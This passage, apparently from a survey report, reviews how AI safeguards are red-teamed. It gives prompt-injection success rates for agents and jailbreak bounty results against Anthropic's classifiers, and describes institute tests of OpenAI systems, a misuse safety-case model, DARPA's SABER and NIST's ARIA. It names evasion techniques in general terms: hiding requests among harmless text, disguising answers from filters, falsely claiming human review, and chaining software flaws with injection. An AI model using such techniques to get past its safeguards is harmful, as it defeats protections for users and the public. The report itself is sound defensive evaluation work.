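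*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and testers from the UK institute attacked the agent in AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model and the entry point were the same, so the increase shows how weak the old attacks were. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings that they had not been designed for.

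CAISI also repeated attacks without changing them. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. It didn't rise further because the attacks worked much less often on some tasks than on others. If every independent attempt had a 57% chance of success on each task, 25 attempts would almost always succeed. An attacker who revised the wording after each failure might have succeeded more often.

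Another reason CAISI recommends reporting each task separately is that an average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, even though an owner would care far more about the program.

#### Figures from developers

Some developers now report attack success by entry point and number of attempts in system cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for the later Opus 5, and Anthropic writes in that model's card that it resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an Anthropic post on browser defences give figures for the older Opus 4.5.

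| Target | Way in | Conditions | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 models, 2025 competition | Typed messages | Share of sessions, no added defences | 5.7% | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| The same | Hidden instructions | The same | 27.1% | The same |
| GPT-4o-mini, LLMail-Inject Level 4 | Email | Share of teams, all defences | 17% | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Office data | Old attacks; new attacks | 11%; 81% | CAISI |
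| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agent's data, five tasks | 1 attempt; 25 attempts | 57%; 80% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 1; 10; 100 attempts | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of single attacks, without safeguards; with improved ones | 8.0%; 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | No safeguards, 1 attempt; 200 attempts | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
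| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Safeguards, 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8; Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 5.5%; 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Figures in the same row are the safest to compare, because only one condition changes between them. The two computer-use rows for Opus 4.6 can also be compared at 200 attempts. Safeguards cut the attacker's success rate there by about 21 percentage points, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

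The coding and computer-use tests used the same model and the same number of attempts, so their results show that Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable in computer use (78.6%) than in coding (0%). They don't show how much danger screen control adds to an otherwise identical agent, because the tasks also differed. The two competition rows have the same limitation.

The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures are a better guide to progress than a comparison of the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts with the 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15. Both of those percentages come from Gray Swan, but the company may have changed its attacks between models, and the comparison is fair only if it didn't.

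The 1.4% browser figure for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that worked, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 76% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if the successes were concentrated in a few environments.

Opus 5's browser result is the most encouraging in the table. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 2.3%, and it applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

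### How much weight competitions deserve

The best argument for competitions is that many people try things that one team or program would not. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people beat even the challenges that had defeated the automated search. LLMail-Inject collected 208,095 distinct emails, and when Abdelnabi and colleagues used a program to group similar ones, about 92,600 didn't fit any group. That is far more variety than the older benchmarks offer, since they fill in a few fixed templates, though it doesn't prove there were thousands of different ideas.

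CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that competitions remain useful when models have learned to resist known attacks. In the later Gray Swan contest, people broke all 13 models at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A tester with a small budget could therefore reasonably start with the most robust model.

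The objections to competitions are mostly about measurement. Entrants are self-selected, and may be better than ordinary criminals at writing clever prompts but worse at planning a prolonged attack on one company. Someone whose method works on a valuable product may not want to enter it in a contest whose organisers keep or publish every submission.

Prize rules also affect where participants focus their effort. LLMail-Inject gave more points for solving a combination early and for solving difficult ones. Teams often worked on one combination for a long time and then used the same method on others, which made the later ones look easier. In the 2025 competition, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late, after participants had practised on the other models for weeks. They warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3.

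These objections weaken the success rates much more than the evidence from individual break-ins. A verified break-in proves that a way in exists, regardless of who found it or why. But a competition's success rate can't be treated as the risk to a particular company, and a difference in success rates between two entry points may reflect where the prize money was.

Organisers could get better comparisons by assigning some teams to entry points at random, giving each the same number of attempts, and publishing results by team. Gray Swan is well placed to do this because its contest now recurs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. If each round included one unchanged agent from the round before, organisers could see how much attackers had improved before crediting a new model with better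 defences.

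## Testing of frontier models' misuse safeguards before and after release

Most of those competitions tested whether a stranger could turn an agent against the person using it. Misuse safeguards instead have to stop a hostile user, such as someone who wants a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon. Companies that build the most capable models have paid outsiders to attack these safeguards, invited the public to try, and given two government institutes information that no customer would get.

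### Safeguards on, partly on and off

Testing a model with all its safeguards switched off measures what it can do for someone who has already got past them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes such a test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and the models lacked the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks. The models' abilities are alarming, but the test did not measure how easily a customer could use them this way.

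A developer has little need to show that a model's safeguards work if the model can't help with an attack even without them. If it can, the developer has to test the model with all its safeguards on to measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get that help.

Testing with only some safeguards turned on shows how much each one contributes. It can also expose faults that another layer would hide. Swiss Post made this possible in its 2026 test by removing the outermost network protection.

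Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the effect of each layer of a defence by replaying a sample of attackers' prompts against several versions of Claude. The prompts produced a harmful answer about 16% of the time on a version with no safety training and 14% on one with it. A filter on the user's requests cut this to 2%, and a second filter on the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded the forbidden questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing.

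The attackers had written these prompts for a system with both filters. An attacker who faced only the first filter would write different prompts and might beat it far more than 2% of the time.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to product

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has published results from several phases of testing this defence. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They use a language model to generate examples of harmless and harmful conversations from this list, then train filters, called classifiers, on those examples. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through.

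#### The invited test of the prototype

For two months, invited testers tried to get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those chosen took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions and gave the testers a description of the system's architecture. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, testers could revise a submission once, after learning which answers had passed.

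The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five.

Some of these partial successes were less dangerous than they looked. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly came from exploiting the grading, for example by getting very long answers that earned points for general technical detail. The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The test therefore showed that a filter could resist this group of attackers when it was so strict that it was almost unusable.

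One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers did not count it because they traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Excluding it was reasonable for measuring the classifier but too generous for measuring the product, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any component.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and then six minutes per question, while an attacker without one needs five hours for every question. Getting five answers would take 40.5 hours with the universal jailbreak and only 25 without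 it, but getting a hundred would take 50 hours with it and 500 without. Preventing universal jailbreaks is therefore a sensible goal against long projects, but a poor one if a handful of answers can do serious harm.

#### The revised system and the public demonstration

Anthropic's researchers made the classifiers usable by adding more examples of harmless content, resetting the thresholds for blocking text, and building the classifiers from a smaller model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the revised system refused 0.38 percentage points more of the company's ordinary traffic than Claude alone did. The difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The revised system also needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone.

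The company tested this version with 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Some were designed to target classifiers, but none were revised after failing. The AgentDojo experiments with fixed and adaptive attacks showed how misleading results from fixed attacks can be.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

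If the demonstration had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported no break. Prize money may also have affected the timing, because the company announced the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes only on the third day.

The demonstration made the attackers' work easier in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

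The rise from zero universal jailbreaks in the invited test to one in the demonstration does not show that the classifiers became weaker. If both systems had been equally hard to break per hour of work, a single universal jailbreak would have occurred in the demonstration rather than the invited test about 44% of the time. The questions, feedback, participants and strictness of the filters also changed between the two.

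#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. The researchers replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question.

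This cost 50% more to run, so the researchers put a cheap filter in front that passed only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost. The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the researchers' version of the older system.

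The researchers attacked all four designs through bounty programmes with eight questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. A dash in the table means the account's main text gives no figure.

| Version tested | People | Hours | Queries | Result | Ordinary traffic refused |
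|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active | 4,720 | – | No universal jailbreak | 44% |
| Revised system, automated test | None | – | 10,000 | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than Claude alone |
| Public demonstration | 339 | 3,700 | Over 300,000 | 1 universal jailbreak, 1 borderline | – |
| Older design, retested | – | – | 695,000 | 13 high-risk, including 4 universal | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | – | – | 226,000 | 2 high-risk, including 1 universal | 0.038% |
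| Two-stage filter | – | – | 569,000 | 5 high-risk, none universal | 0.036% |
| Final system | – | 1,736 | 198,000 | 1 high-risk, not universal | 0.050% |

In the last four rows, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities falls from 0.019 per thousand queries to 0.005, but the final figure rests on a single vulnerability. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence of improvement. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and a split at least that favourable would occur less than 5% of the time if all the designs were equally easy to break.

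Both calculations assume that the vulnerabilities were independent and that a query took the same effort in each programme, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. The testers of the final system sent about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably automated or small variations on one idea. Before testing the last two designs, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

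Discovery times differ less clearly between the systems. The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system had the longest time to a first high-risk vulnerability, at 30 hours. But the vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average. The final system also had only one such vulnerability, and the shortest time tends to be higher when there are fewer results.

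The entry "none universal" for the two-stage filter also needs correcting. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had not found them in more than half a million queries. The final system's clean record therefore applies only to attacks by bounty participants, and an expert team might still break it.

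### What the government institutes received

Two government institutes have attacked successive versions of the same defence with much more inside information than bounty participants had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The company gave them early versions of the classifiers and copies of its models with none, some or all of the safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. It also gave them descriptions of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, the detailed rules on forbidden content, and the classifiers' scores as they worked, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding.

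The institutes found several universal jailbreaks. One disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Testers also got text past some early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. More recently, the institutes built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

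OpenAI gave AISI similar help in testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards, including account bans, so testers could examine other parts of the system.

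The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some covered the classifiers and others the surrounding product, such as ways for harmful text to enter or leave without passing through a filter. OpenAI made fixes, AISI attacked again, and the two met roughly every week.

CAISI tested a different danger in ChatGPT Agent, an AI agent that can use websites and a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access before release and later attacked the released product. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with prompt injection, an outsider could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The complete attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws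 within one business day. A team that tested only the software or only the model could easily have dismissed the part of the problem it found.

In the next table, "not stated" refers to the companies' own posts of September 2025.

| Test | Access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Prototypes, documents, classifier scores, models with none to all of the safeguards | About a year; hours not stated | Several universal jailbreaks; number not stated |
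| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, policy guidance, monitors' reasoning, some safeguards and account bans off | From May 2025; hours not stated | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | July 2025; hours not stated | Two new flaws; combined attack worked about 50% of the time |
| Other tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards | Not stated | Over 5,000 hours in three campaigns | Not stated |

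Both companies believe that the extra access helped the testers find more. The AI Security Institute also says, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that private tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. NIST says that CAISI's work led to security improvements. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a similar collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

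The belief is plausible, but these tests can't show how much the access contributed. Neither company describes a comparable group of experts who did the same work without it. The institutes also had months to learn the systems and direct contact with the engineers, with whom embedded evaluators would work even more closely. In addition, the developers made repairs between attacks.

#### Would an account ban have stopped them?

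By the end of the most intensive period of testing, AISI could still find universal attacks on OpenAI's full system, but developing them took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect a real attacker through its monitoring while they were developing such an attack, and eventually ban the account.

This is a prediction about a safeguard that was switched off during the test. A ban would inconvenience an attacker, who might still spread attempts over many accounts, or develop the attack on a substitute system, as in the STACK experiment, and send only the finished version to OpenAI. Only a separate test can show how much a ban would delay someone who used these methods.

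### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked safeguards from several companies, which allows a rough comparison over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers its tests since November 2023. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

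The relative gain is large, but several hours is still less than a working day. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and says that the time experts need to find them has risen only for certain models and categories of request.

In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described uneven progress on safeguards. Companies have concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, and his team could still get past the safeguards on other requests in around ten minutes. The time needed to get past the latest models' safeguards also differed by company, from about 30 minutes for some to five hours for others. A single average for frontier models would hide this variation, which matters because an attacker can choose the weakest model.

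The trend would be easier to interpret if AISI also published how many testers produced each reported time and what access they had, since the testers' skill and inside information may have changed between model generations.

A newer comparison, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated how much money, rather than how many hours, an attacker would need to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. They did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test gives only a minimum cost for those two models.

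### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs to know more than that an attack takes five hours or $300. It also needs to know who would spend that much time or money and how much harm they could then do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use such figures to estimate the harm. The paper considers a novice attacker who works alone and has less than $30,000.

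Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what this novice would need. Each member of a red team then tries to get the guarded model to answer as many as possible, and the developer records the hours spent against the number answered, with partial credit for partial answers. The result is a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each tester. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, most of the hours are spent at the start and later requests take little time; otherwise, the total keeps rising with every request.

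The developer combines these curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make Q requests a day. The safety case assumes that the safeguards delay the novice without changing anything else:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Here p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends *t* days on it. Suppose 100 requests take 20 days with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards adds 30 days. An attacker who faces the safeguards is then only as likely to succeed after 50 days as one with the unguarded model is after 20.

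Many attackers would give up before then. The model therefore needs an estimate of how long people persist, written f(t), along with the number of attempts a year, *a*, and the damage from a successful one, D. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this for a world with the guarded model and for a world without any such model. The difference is the risk that releasing the guarded model adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

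In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack, and each can make five requests a day. Getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes 30 extra days, and getting 250 past them takes 50. Nobody gets anything useful in the first 20 days.

| Attacker gives up after | Attempts a year | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
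| 50 days | 3 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 days | 1 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Releasing the model without safeguards would add 0.55 successful attacks a year, and releasing it with safeguards adds 0.09. Multiplying the number of added attacks by the damage per attack gives the added damage per year, which the developer compares with its limit.

#### Why the testers get so much access

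Clymer and colleagues require the red team to have at least the resources a novice would have, including information about the safeguards. They also want the testers to be more skilled, on average, than a novice and to earn large sums if they succeed.

These conditions make it more likely that any error will overestimate the risk. If the testers knew less than real attackers, they would take longer to evade the safeguards, so E(r) would be too high and the estimated risk too low. Well-informed testers make E(r) too low, which might lead the developer to strengthen a system that was already good enough. That can be expensive, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could end up "crying wolf".

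During the main test, the developer doesn't ban testers, but tells them when it would have and adds the time needed to replace a banned account to their score. A second red team measures that time separately by getting new accounts past the company's identity checks. Supporting OpenAI's conclusion about bans requires this sort of measurement.

#### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can still choose values that make the result cautious. This works for some of the assumptions. For example, they assume that jailbroken answers are as good as those from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% under two methods of disguising the conversation. Ignoring this loss of accuracy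 makes the estimated risk too high, which is safer than making it too low.

The assumption that attackers work independently is less safe. One skilled person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it, and E(r) then falls to almost nothing for everyone else. In the example, the added risk would rise from 0.09 successful attacks a year to 0.55. AISI's 40-fold increase in discovery time makes this less likely, but doesn't slow down copying once a jailbreak is published.

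The safety case deals with this through continued testing after release. The red team watches social media and black markets for new methods, and the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. However, the simulation used illustrative values, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

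Another problem is that the risk model uses the same number of attempts whether or not the AI exists. A capable assistant might encourage people who would never have tried alone. If releasing the guarded model doubled the attempts in the example from ten to twenty, successes would rise from 0.16 to 0.32 a year, and the added risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.25.

Estimates of attackers' persistence matter just as much. One extra attacker willing to spend 100 days would raise the added risk in the example by two-thirds. Experts have to guess such numbers from very few real cases, and red-teaming won't improve their guesses. The model is probably best used to compare two sets of safeguards under the same guesses, since its estimate of the absolute risk could be wrong by a large factor.

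The attacker may also choose requests more cleverly than in the model, where novices ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, testers got past the safeguards on the hardest question in only 4 reports and on the easiest in more than 30. A sensible attacker would ask the easy questions and look elsewhere for the other answers.

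The assumption that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm is the hardest to defend in late 2026. It may hold for building a biological weapon, which takes laboratory work as well as advice. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, now that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needs 15 hours to break into AISI's simulated network without human help. Real networks have defenders, and customers face safeguards that the test left out. But if a jailbreak removed those safeguards, a developer that took a month to respond would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop this quickly as an open problem.

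## Proposed schemes for staging access to AI systems

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much inside information to give the government institutes that attacked their safeguards. Other organisations have proposed setting testers' access in advance, or varying it to see what difference it makes. Few have published a comparison of access levels, so readers have to judge most of these schemes by their designs.

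### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

DARPA, which also ran HACMS, has hired companies to help a red team attack self-driving military vehicles and drones in the field. DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that researchers have mostly attacked AI models in laboratories, where they could control the input exactly and read the weights. On a battlefield, someone who prints a pattern to confuse a vehicle's camera has to allow for distance, glare and bad weather, and may never see the weights.

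DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, and wants to know how close an attacker can get to it in practice. That bound holds only if the laboratory attacks were the strongest possible, and studies of image classifiers have repeatedly found that such attacks could be improved.

SABER lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle as it navigates cross-country. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment is the baseline, in which a government team attacks with existing tools. In the later experiments, it also uses tools that contractors have developed or adapted for SABER.

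In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model". The red team may interfere with the vehicle's surroundings, its sensors, the stored training data, the computers that train and deliver new versions of the model, or the model itself.

#### Four levels of access

The call for bids promises the testers no access in advance: no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), published 19 days later, says the exercises will try white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access, giving the red team different amounts of information so that DARPA can examine the effect. The bidder who asked about these levels called the last one "no box",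 so hidden-box probably means that attackers can't even query the model.

The two documents are compatible if DARPA starts the team with nothing and hands over more later, or if the team has to break in to gain white-box access. Only the first arrangement would give a fair comparison. If the team had to break in, its white-box results would come mostly from when security was weakest, making the benefit of access look larger than it is. Leg-ups in bank tests have the opposite effect, making the benefit look smaller than it is.

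DARPA would also need to test every level of access within the same experiment. If the team had hidden-box access in month one and white-box access in month nine, any improvement could come from the greater access, new tools or the team's added practice.

#### Only attacks on the AI count

The red team may break into a vehicle's computers to change the model's weights or feed it false sensor data, so that the vehicle steers badly, but the team may not take over the steering directly. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, explains that cyberattacks and electronic warfare are acceptable means of attack, but the effect must be on the AI.

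This restriction keeps the programme focused on the weaknesses that AI adds, since the defence department already has phases of testing for ordinary cyberattacks. But a real attacker will take the easiest route. A vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to hijack through its steering, so a buyer would need both kinds of test.

SABER also excludes language models, so its results will be of limited use for judging how safe a chatbot or an office agent is. It covers discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by deciding whether the object ahead is a rock or a bush. DARPA expects these models to be widespread in military systems soon. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry already red-teams language models but pays little attention to classic machine learning in battlefield systems.

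#### A score that can reward doing nothing

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the vehicle's performance with the attack divided by its performance without it, so a vehicle that slows from 20 km/h to 15 has a P of 0.75. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in that exercise. A damaging, quick and cheap attack makes all three terms small and the score large.

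The table applies the formula to four invented cases with two sets of weights. The first set weights performance at 50% and time and cost at 25% each. The second weights performance at 90%.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score, performance 50% | Score, performance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Much more damaging, slow and expensive | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.54 | 2.22 |
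| As damaging as the baseline, quick and cheap | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| No attack at all | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. With the first set of weights, a team that did nothing would beat its baseline by 25% and pass the first two targets. A team that made its old attack cheaper and faster would pass all three without slowing the vehicle any further. The second set gives the best score to the most damaging attack and the worst to doing nothing.

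DARPA can avoid the problem by giving performance enough weight in the score. It intends the score to show trade-offs between damage, time and cost, but reporting the three numbers separately would show them better than any single score.

For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides list the drones' mission success rate as the measure without an attack and their failure rate as the measure under attack. Dividing the second by the first would make P rise as the attack improved, which would lower the red team's score. The call for bids avoids this by using the same performance measure in both conditions.

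#### What a higher score would show

Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess these vehicles better than a team without them. The baseline is meant to provide the comparison, but by month nine the red team will have had practice as well as better tools. DARPA also says it will share feedback with the vehicles' developers. If the developers make repairs between experiments, the tools could improve without the score rising.

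If the team used only its month-one tools for half of the month-nine attacks, DARPA could estimate how much of the improvement came from practice. Testing on an unrepaired copy of the vehicle's software would keep repairs from affecting the comparison.

#### Awards and timing

*Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that in February 2026 BAE Systems won a SABER contract worth $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin won one worth $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks on AI systems and take part in field tests.

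If the 24 months began with one of these awards, the first exercise started between June and September 2026, and the programme will end in early 2028. No results are public yet, and outsiders may never see the most useful ones, because participants in the experiments need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### ARIA: three kinds of test on one application

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) varies the kind of test rather than the attacker's access. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing, all of which every application goes through. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

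One of the pilot's scenarios was called TV Spoilers. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a broadcaster's chatbot is supposed to discuss a series without revealing how it ends. The chatbot does not reveal the ending in its answers to 98 of 100 prepared questions. Red-teamers extract the ending in 12 of 20 conversations, while ordinary viewers come across it in 2 of 1,000.

The prepared questions show that the safeguard usually works, and the red team shows that a determined person can defeat it. The field test measures how often it fails in normal use. At that rate, a broadcaster with 50,000 conversations a day could expect its system to spoil the ending about 100 times each day. Nobody could calculate any of these results from the other two.

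*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining red teaming, to identify failures, with field testing, to find out how common they are. It also argues that tests of a model's immediate output miss changes in how people behave after using it. A field test could pick up some of these changes, though a short one would miss any that take months to develop.

Five organisations submitted seven text-based applications to the pilot. Professional assessors annotated the conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. The researchers combined the results in "measurement trees", diagrams that show how a summary is built from many detailed scores. NIST (2025) concludes that all three levels can supply both expert judgements and testers' perceptions for the summary.

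That finding concerns whether the method is workable, not which applications are safe. *Branching Out* (2025) presents trees for three language models, each on a different task to prevent anyone from ranking them. Avoiding a ranking was sensible because the scores did not yet account for measurement uncertainty, but buyers cannot use the pilot to choose an application. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA isn't meant to certify products.

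The organisers of a later exercise chose red-teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes this three-day exercise, held at the CAMLIS cybersecurity conference in October 2024. Two teams attacked AI-based office software from four model owners and judged how useful a NIST list of risks was as a guide.

Choosing testers who have already done well is a reasonable way to find more faults. But comparing their success rate with the pilot's would be a mistake, because both the testers and the targets changed. Some high scorers were probably lucky in the pilot and would do less well a second time.

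### Access levels for outside evaluators

Proposals about frontier models often start from the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which observed that outside auditors of leading models could mostly just send inputs and read the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see what it can be made to do.

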